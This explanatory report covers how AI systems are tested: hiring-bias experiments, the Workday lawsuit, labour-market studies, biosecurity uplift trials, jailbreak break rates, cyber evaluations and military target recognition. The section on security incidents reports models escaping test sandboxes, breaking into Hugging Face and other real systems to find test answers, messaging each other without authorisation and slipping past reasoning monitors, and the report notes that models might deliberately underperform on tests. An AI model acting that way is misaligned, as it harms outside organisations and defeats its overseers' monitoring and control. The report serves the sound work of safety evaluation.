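An experiment can separate the effect of a person's sex or race from everything else on the résumé, which an audit of real applicants cannot do. The tester writes a résumé, makes copies that differ only in the name, and submits them all. Economists have long used experiments like this, by post and email, to test human recruiters. They are much cheaper to run with a language model, which can score thousands of résumés in an hour.

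*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five widely used models scored about 361,000 résumés. The researchers randomly assigned names associated with men or women and with Black or white Americans, so any consistent difference in average scores had to come from the names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that if an employer hired everyone above a certain score, the chance of being hired would differ by about one to three percentage points.

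A bias audit could easily miss such a gap. If an employer selects 30% of one group and 27% of another, the impact ratio is 0.9, which passes. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z is only 1.5, so the significance test would not detect the gap either. The same three-point gap would matter far more for a competitive job, where the selection rates might be 5% and 2%.

These experiments can miss some forms of discrimination because people's résumés differ in more than their names. A tool that marks down gaps in employment may disadvantage women who took time off to raise children, and changing "Emily" to "Greg" would not reveal this, since both copies have the same gap. The results also depend on the model and its instructions. The models in this experiment are now well out of date, and an employer's hiring software may combine a model with filters and settings that outsiders can't see.

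### Mobley v. Workday

How hard it is for outsiders to get evidence is central to the best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His lawyers argue that the software could have inferred his race from his résumé, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

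The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits like Mobley's.

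In May 2025 the judge's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley and four other plaintiffs to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that applicants may bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's case page *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action that also covers race, sex and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

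Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's objections, which are partly about missing data. The company argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, since each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over do not include applicants' ages. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants without that information.

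Workday also points out, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased. Rejection is also the most common result. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, according to figures the plaintiffs cite in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A much better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with the features on and with them off.

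### Why no test before release can measure job loss

Suppose a new program lets translators work twice as fast. A company employs 100 of them, who each translate 10 documents a week. If customers still want 1,000 documents a week, the company needs only 50 translators. If lower prices double the demand, it still needs 100, and if demand triples, it has to hire 50 more. A test of the program would give the same result in all three cases because it doesn't measure customer demand.

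Tests before release can at least measure whether AI can do the work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

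This is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean that 41% of freelancers will lose their work. Somebody still has to check which four projects in ten the agent did properly, and for some kinds of work checking takes nearly as long as doing the project. The index also leaves out projects that need much discussion with the client. On the other hand, the scoring counts slightly worse work as a failure, though a client may happily accept it for a hundredth of the price.

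Measures of exposure cover far more occupations. Researchers divide each job into tasks and estimate which ones AI could speed up. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Exposure does not distinguish translators who lose their jobs from those who get more work, so it is mostly useful for choosing which occupations to study.

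### What payroll data show

Two prominent 2025 studies of pay and employment records reached different conclusions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. It found that since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

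For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who had adopted chatbots fared no differently on either measure from those who had not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

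Both results may be right. The US finding is about young workers, while the Danish one is an average over all ages. If a tenth of the people in an occupation are under 26, a 13% fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only 1.3%. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets, and employers in the two countries may have reacted differently.

The two designs can also miss different things. The US study compares occupations within the same firm, so a firm that is shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI does not distort the result. But it does not identify which firms use AI, and something other than AI may have hurt the exposed occupations at many firms at once. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The researchers found a similar pattern when they excluded computer occupations,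 which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The Danish study has data on who uses AI, but it would miss harm that falls on users and non-users alike. If customers start translating their own documents with a chatbot, all translators lose business, whether or not they use chatbots themselves. Comparing translators who use chatbots with those who don't would then show no effect.

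Both studies also use data that is old for a technology changing this quickly. The Danish records end in 2024 and the US ones in mid-2025, when the best agents could do almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Payroll data will eventually show how employers responded to the models of 2026, but by then employers will already have decided whether to keep many of the workers concerned.

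## Testing whether AI systems help attackers

Before an AI system is released, testers have to find out whether it could help attackers, often by using harmless tasks in place of the real ones. They check whether the model has dangerous knowledge or skills, whether people could do more harm with it than without it, and whether its safeguards keep them from getting that help.

| Test | What goes in | How testers score it | What a result supports |
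|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Expert-written questions, or simulated computers to break into, usually with safeguards off | Share of correct answers or successful break-ins, often next to experts' scores | A low score suggests the model cannot help much; a high score calls for further tests |
| Uplift study | People who attempt a safe task, some with the AI system and others with ordinary tools | Experts grade the work without knowing who had AI | An estimate of how much the system helps those people with that task |
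| Red teaming of safeguards | Attempts to get forbidden help from a model with its safeguards on | Share of attempts that succeed | Proof that the safeguards can fail, and a rough idea of how much effort that takes |

A model can do very well on a benchmark and still add little to what an attacker could find with a search engine. Or it might have safeguards that hardly anyone gets past, even though it would greatly help anyone who did.

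### What a benchmark can rule out

In biology and chemistry, testers give the model questions with known answers, such as why an experiment failed, and compare its score with that of experts. In cybersecurity, they often use a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. Testers usually switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do, including things the released version would refuse to do.

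A low score on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge used to be good evidence that a model was safe. A model that knew less virology than a student was unlikely to give that student expert skills. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models now beat experts on most such benchmarks, so the scores no longer rule out danger.

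High benchmark scores do not establish that a model helps attackers. An expert who writes a benchmark question knows which details matter, while a beginner may leave out the crucial one and not notice that the answer is wrong. Low scores have also become less reassuring, because a model might deliberately underperform in a test, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

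### How an uplift study works

An uplift study tests people as well as the model. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with the AI system and the internet, and the other with only the internet. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ in talent, motivation and education only by chance. Without the internet-only group, researchers would credit the AI system with everything that people could have looked up anyway.

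Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills, called a proxy task, or ask for a written plan. Experts then grade the results without knowing which group each came from, because a grader who knew might expect better work from the people with AI and mark it more generously.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure, the uplift ratio:

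U = performance with AI / performance without AI

U is 3 whether the success rate rises from 10% in the internet group to 30% in the AI group or from 0.1% to 0.3%, so the ratio is of little use without the success rates themselves. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system lets people do something they could not do before. In a small study, however, the internet group may have no successes just by chance. If 5% of people can do the task without AI, a group of 20 will have no successes 36% of the time.

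The word "uplift" is also used for very different kinds of studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in 2026, avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or exactly what the study estimates.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 77 beginners to work with leading language models and 76 to work with only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that required some of the skills needed to build a virus. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, and the staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

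Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help, though it is decent evidence against the very large effects some people feared.

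There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

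Written tests have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But participants in a written test can copy the model's answer, while someone in a laboratory still has to do the work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI system on its own, which would show how much of a group's score comes from copying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

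### Why a proxy task can mislead in both directions

The laboratory trial probably made some parts of the work too easy. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and then make the steps work together. Someone who completed every task in the trial could easily fail at that.

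But the trial may also understate how much AI could help. The participants were beginners, and many did not use the models well. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. A determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks, or already have a degree in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that well-resourced groups may gain relatively less from AI because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

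The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND made of the participants' chats. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 do better. A repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

Even a precise uplift ratio would not be enough to work out how much more likely an attack has become, because the likelihood also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else stops them. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is only a judgement, but it illustrates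 how much the uplift ratio can differ from the increase in risk.

METR, whose researcher helped lead the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. It says this makes sense only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

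### Plans on paper

Testing written plans costs less than testing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with a little scientific training planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model from the start, and a third planned with the search engine on one day and revised the plan with the model on the next. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them, using criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

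Plans made with the model sometimes scored as high as an expert's instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Even if a plan is good, the model adds little if people can write one nearly as good with a search engine. The comparison between the two days is less convincing than the one between groups because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time.

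A small trial may show little about whether an AI system helps attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection gave ten beginners its new model, Beam, and ten others an existing model, Kimi K3, and had them plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material help.

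That conclusion is too strong. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models with each other but could not measure how much either helps beyond a search engine.

### How well safeguards hold

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Red teamers try to get past both. If they fail, that proves only that these testers did not find a way through with the methods and time they had.

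The testing company Gray Swan publishes current results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes benchmarks of attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation. The main score is the chance of a break in one attempt. The table's one-attempt figures are Gray Swan's results from November 2026. The last two columns extend the biological figure to repeated attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of a break. The chance of at least one break in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

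| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 10 attempts | Biological, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

If the company closes an account after three attempts, the chance of a biological break for GPT-6.2 Astra is only about 8%, though an attacker can raise it by opening another account.

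Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance of a break, but a trick that has failed 50 times will probably fail again. Results from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions suggest that success depends heavily on the attacker. Of 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, 2.8% succeeded, but only 26% of the people achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill very likely explains much of the difference.

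Gray Swan uses these competitions to collect attacks for its tests. The attacks are therefore better than most people could devise, but a skilled attacker who adapted to one model might devise better ones.

The one-attempt figure also does not measure whether the answer would have been correct or whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. Since stricter safeguards also block some legitimate requests, a fair comparison between models has to include how often each one refuses harmless questions.

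### Why cyber tests wear out

Testing is more direct in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. But these tests soon become too easy. Anthropic started in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges and has since moved on to tests in which models must find previously unknown flaws in software. Once every model scores 95%, researchers can no longer use the test to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that such scores may also mean that companies are training on the test (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

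Harder tests cost more to build and run. Axios reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a version of a popular benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 challenges would cost $2 million to $4 million, and the flaws would be much less useful for testing once anyone published them. Longer challenges also need more computing power, since a model may work on one for many hours and testers have to repeat each challenge to get a reliable result.

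A tester can avoid buying flaws by including tasks that nobody knows how to solve. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Such tasks leave room for better models to score higher, but a failure is hard to interpret because the task may be impossible.

### When the tests caused security incidents

In July 2026, these unsolved tasks contributed to a serious security breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. No person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many copies of the models were supposed to be working separately but had found ways to exchange messages. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed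 were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company. OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular, in which its models broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

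Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the models internet access to make its test realistic. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, partly because a person who reviewed one model's malicious code rejected it.

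The incidents are strong evidence that the skills measured in simulations carry over to real systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often released models would behave this way, because testers had switched off safeguards and told the models to break into something. For some models, AISI had also mistakenly made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation. It later found a fourth incident, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and changed its mind. It concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped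 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A test for dangerous abilities therefore needs the kind of protection laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These testers should normally cut the test off from the internet, check the isolation before each evaluation, and tell the model which systems it may attack. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the model so they can stop it immediately. AISI is making similar changes.

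These precautions have drawbacks. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without access to it may seem less capable than it is. And if testers can use only tasks with a known solution, they lose a convenient source of very hard tasks, just as the easier ones are becoming less useful.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

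Testing only just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's experience supports him. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access during training in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the earlier activity was.

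## Testing whether a military system recognises targets correctly

Testers check software that picks out tanks in drone video by showing it images whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes. This looks easier than testing whether a chatbot might help someone build a weapon, but the result depends heavily on which images they use. The same software can be right about nine in ten targets on one battlefield and only one in three on another.

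The best-known American system of this kind began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to find objects in drone footage. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record", according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

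### From the camera to the list of targets

When a drone films a road with military and civilian traffic, the camera's resolution limits how well software can tell the vehicles apart. A seven-metre truck is about 23 pixels long if each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, but only seven pixels long if each covers a metre. At seven pixels, even an expert may be unable to tell an army lorry from a removal van. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless testers also report the sensor, the drone's height and the camera angle.

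The software draws a box around everything that might be a vehicle. Testers have drawn their own boxes around the real vehicles beforehand, and count a vehicle as found if the two boxes overlap enough. A common rule is that the shared area must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real vehicles that the software finds. False alarms are harder to express as a percentage at this stage, because nobody can count the rocks and shadows that the software correctly ignored, so testers often report the number of false alarms per image or per square kilometre.

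Next, the software assigns each object to a class. Testers record the results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares each object's true class with the class the software assigned. This example uses invented figures for 1,000 vehicles.

| What the vehicle was | Called a tank | Called a military truck | Called civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (100) | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| Military truck (100) | 3 | 77 | 20 |
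| Civilian vehicle (800) | 0 | 40 | 760 |

The software classifies 929 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or 93%. But of the 123 vehicles it labels military trucks, 40 are civilian, or about a third. Software that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 80% without finding any targets. The matrix also separates mistakes that might kill civilians, such as labelling a civilian vehicle a military truck, from less dangerous ones, such as labelling a military truck a tank, which might waste an expensive missile.

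Each label comes with a confidence score, which operators may use to decide what to look at first. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels with a score of 90% are correct. To check this, testers sort the labels into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

For each group b, n_b is the number of labels, a_b is the share that are correct and c_b is the average confidence. N is the total number of labels. Suppose the software assigns 600 labels with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are correct. It assigns another 400 with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of those are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

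Finally, the system nominates some objects as possible targets, usually those with a score above a cutoff. Small losses at each step add up. If the software detects 90% of the military vehicles, classifies 90% of those as military and gives 95% of those a high enough score, it nominates only 77% of the military vehicles on the road. But precision, the share of nominations that are correct, matters more for civilians.

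### How the same classifier can pass in one place and fail in another

Precision, the share of flagged objects that are actually military, depends on how common military objects are, just as the share of correct face recognition alerts depends on how many passers-by are on the watch list. Suppose a system flags 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. In an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military, it flags 95 military objects and 198 others (2% of 9,900), so only about one in three flagged objects is military.

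In general, if π is the share of objects that are military, d is the detection rate and f is the share of other objects that the system wrongly flags:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to the same system in four places.

| Military objects among 10,000 | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
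| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

A commander might reasonably accept this system near a front line, where a fifth of the objects are military, but reject it over a city. Overall accuracy would not show the difference. The system classifies 97.4% of all objects correctly in the first row and 98.0% in the third, even though most of its nominations in the third row are wrong.

If 100 of 10,000 objects were military, the system could find 95% of them with 90% precision only if it flagged no more than about one civilian object in 940, instead of one in 50. Raising the cutoff alone could not achieve this.

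A test with equal numbers of military and civilian objects makes the system look especially precise. With 500 of each, the system would make 475 correct nominations and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. Precision can also fall during a war. If an army destroys 1,600 of the 2,000 military objects in the first row, a new search of the remaining 8,400 objects will produce 380 correct nominations and 160 wrong ones. Precision drops from 92% to 70%, although the software has not changed.

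These calculations optimistically assume that the 95% and the 2% stay the same everywhere. Where fighters drive ordinary pickup trucks, the system may wrongly flag far more than 2% of civilian vehicles. An operator may reject a wrong nomination before it leads to a strike, but there will be many more to reject in some places than in others.

### What the Pentagon's test rules require

US forces test new systems in two broad phases. Developmental tests happen while engineers are still changing the system, and operational tests check whether troops can use it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out operational and live-fire testing for AI. Live-fire testing examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack.

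The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it with another. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The fourth is an independent set that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar or misleading examples. Testers may struggle to find enough suitable images for it.

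Operational test agencies plan and run the tests. The programme manager, who is in charge of developing the system, must give them access to the model's training data and technical details. The agencies must test the model both on its own and inside the complete system, partly because it may get worse when engineers compress it to fit a drone's computer. Live-fire testers must try to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

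Testing is supposed to continue after troops receive the system. The programme manager has to set criteria for retesting in advance, and monitoring should detect when incoming images start to differ from earlier ones. For programmes on a special oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also reviews the test documents.

The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics but sets no minimum for any of them. Each programme decides which further metrics it needs and how well the model must perform. This is reasonable, because a ship's defences against incoming missiles and software that watches a city should not have the same cutoff. But it means that "passed operational testing" does not correspond to any particular error rate, unlike the green zone in a bank's Basel backtest.

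Some of the required qualities are also hard to measure. Testers have to consider the department's five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, recommended turning such principles into quantities that testers can assess. It also recommended that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI".

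The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a small change in the input can change its answer, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one.

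The guidebook recommends involving testers early and using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software obeys a stated rule. Engineers might be able to prove that a system never nominates a target outside a mapped area, but not that it recognises every tank, because nobody can write an exact mathematical description of how tanks look in images.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals with machines that act physically without continuous human control. One method it covers is runtime assurance, in which a simpler program watches the AI and takes over if the AI exceeds a safe limit. This can keep a drone inside its permitted area, but a simple program can't check whether the drone has recognised a truck correctly.

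A separate Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development, before fielding, and again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, according to the text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected normally do not need this review.

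The table shows which documents apply to three kinds of system.

| System | Manual 5000.101 | AI guidebook | Autonomy guidebook | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that proposes targets to an analyst | Yes | Yes | No | Normally no |
| Drone with an image classifier that finds and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| Language model that recommends strikes | No | Not yet in detail | No | Normally no |

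The guidance is weakest in the last row. The manual excludes generative AI until the department has better procedures for testing it, and the autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. A programme that adds a language model to its image classifier therefore has a detailed test procedure only for the classifier. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that can choose and attack targets without further human action, whether it runs inside a drone or directs one from elsewhere. That definition would close part of the gap but would still exclude software that only makes recommendations.

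### Why realistic tests are hard to build

An army may have thousands of photos of its own tanks but only a few dozen of an enemy's new missile launcher. If developers have 60 images and set aside 20 for an independent test, they lose a third of their training data, and 20 images still give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If all 60 show the launcher in a desert, the software may have partly learned to recognise the desert.

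The US Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental system for finding missiles. Defense One reported in December 2021 that the system had learned from images taken at a slant by one sensor. On images that another sensor took from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, although its own estimate was about 90%. An operator who relied on high confidence scores would have had no warning of the errors.

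Simulation can produce images of any number of launchers in any weather, but these may lack the mud, damage and camera blur of real images. The manual requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings. One way is to photograph some real vehicles, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the software's scores on the two sets of images. If the software finds 95% of the simulated tanks but 80% of the real ones, its simulated results for other vehicles probably overstate its accuracy. Testers can make this comparison only for vehicles they can photograph, which are the ones that least need simulating.

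The number of possible combinations of conditions also makes testing difficult. Twenty types of vehicle, five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, four viewing angles, three heights and three times of day make 14,400 combinations. With 100 images of each, a complete test would need 1.44 million images. Testers can instead include every pair of conditions at least once. This takes at least 100 combinations (20 types of vehicle times five kinds of weather), but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as snow, low sun and a steep viewing angle.

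Some scenes are ambiguous even in perfect weather. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) gives the example of a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan points out that a system with near-perfect accuracy in a clean test may be less accurate in such cases, and recommends testing with thousands of them. He has an interest in more testing because he works for Scale AI, which tests AI models, but his point is sound.

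If nothing visible distinguishes a fighter's truck from a farmer's, no amount of training will help the software tell them apart in a photo. A good test would therefore allow the answer "cannot tell" and measure how often the software gives that answer when it should.

An enemy also has reason to mislead the software. Soldiers can hide a launcher under a tarpaulin so that the system misses it, or build decoys so that it nominates false targets. They might also make civilian vehicles look military. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might provoke friendly fire or civilian deaths, hoping that allies would restrict American forces' use of their bases and airspace. Red teams can test the system with such tricks, but these tests have the same limits as red-team tests of chatbots.

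Developers can respond to a new trick by retraining the model, but earlier test results may not apply to the retrained version. A model that has learned to recognise a new launcher may have become worse at recognising buses. Even training twice on the same data can produce two different models. If developers update the software every two weeks and a full operational test takes two months, the results will always be for an old version. Testers can partly solve this by automatically running every new version on a large set of old cases and saving the full test for major changes.

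Retraining also requires correct labels. If developers treat every nomination that an operator approved as a real target, the model will learn to repeat the operator's mistakes as well as its own. Somebody has to find out afterwards what each object really was, which may be impossible in enemy territory.

### The few public accuracy figures

The most specific public figures for Maven are almost three years old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time.

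Weather seems to have mattered a great deal, but these numbers are not enough to judge whether the system was fit for use. They cover one kind of object and don't include a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate how many of Maven's nominations were right. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out speed. Software that finds 60% of the tanks in a large area within minutes may be more useful than soldiers who would find 84% after several days. Image recognition has improved since, and the current version is probably better, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer figures that show by how much.

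Much of the rest is secret. In 2023, officials would not tell reporters which weapons were going through senior review under Directive 3000.09, and one said the process was classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson had said that no weapon had yet needed such a review. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon had developed no weapons of this kind or had categorised them in a way that avoided the review.

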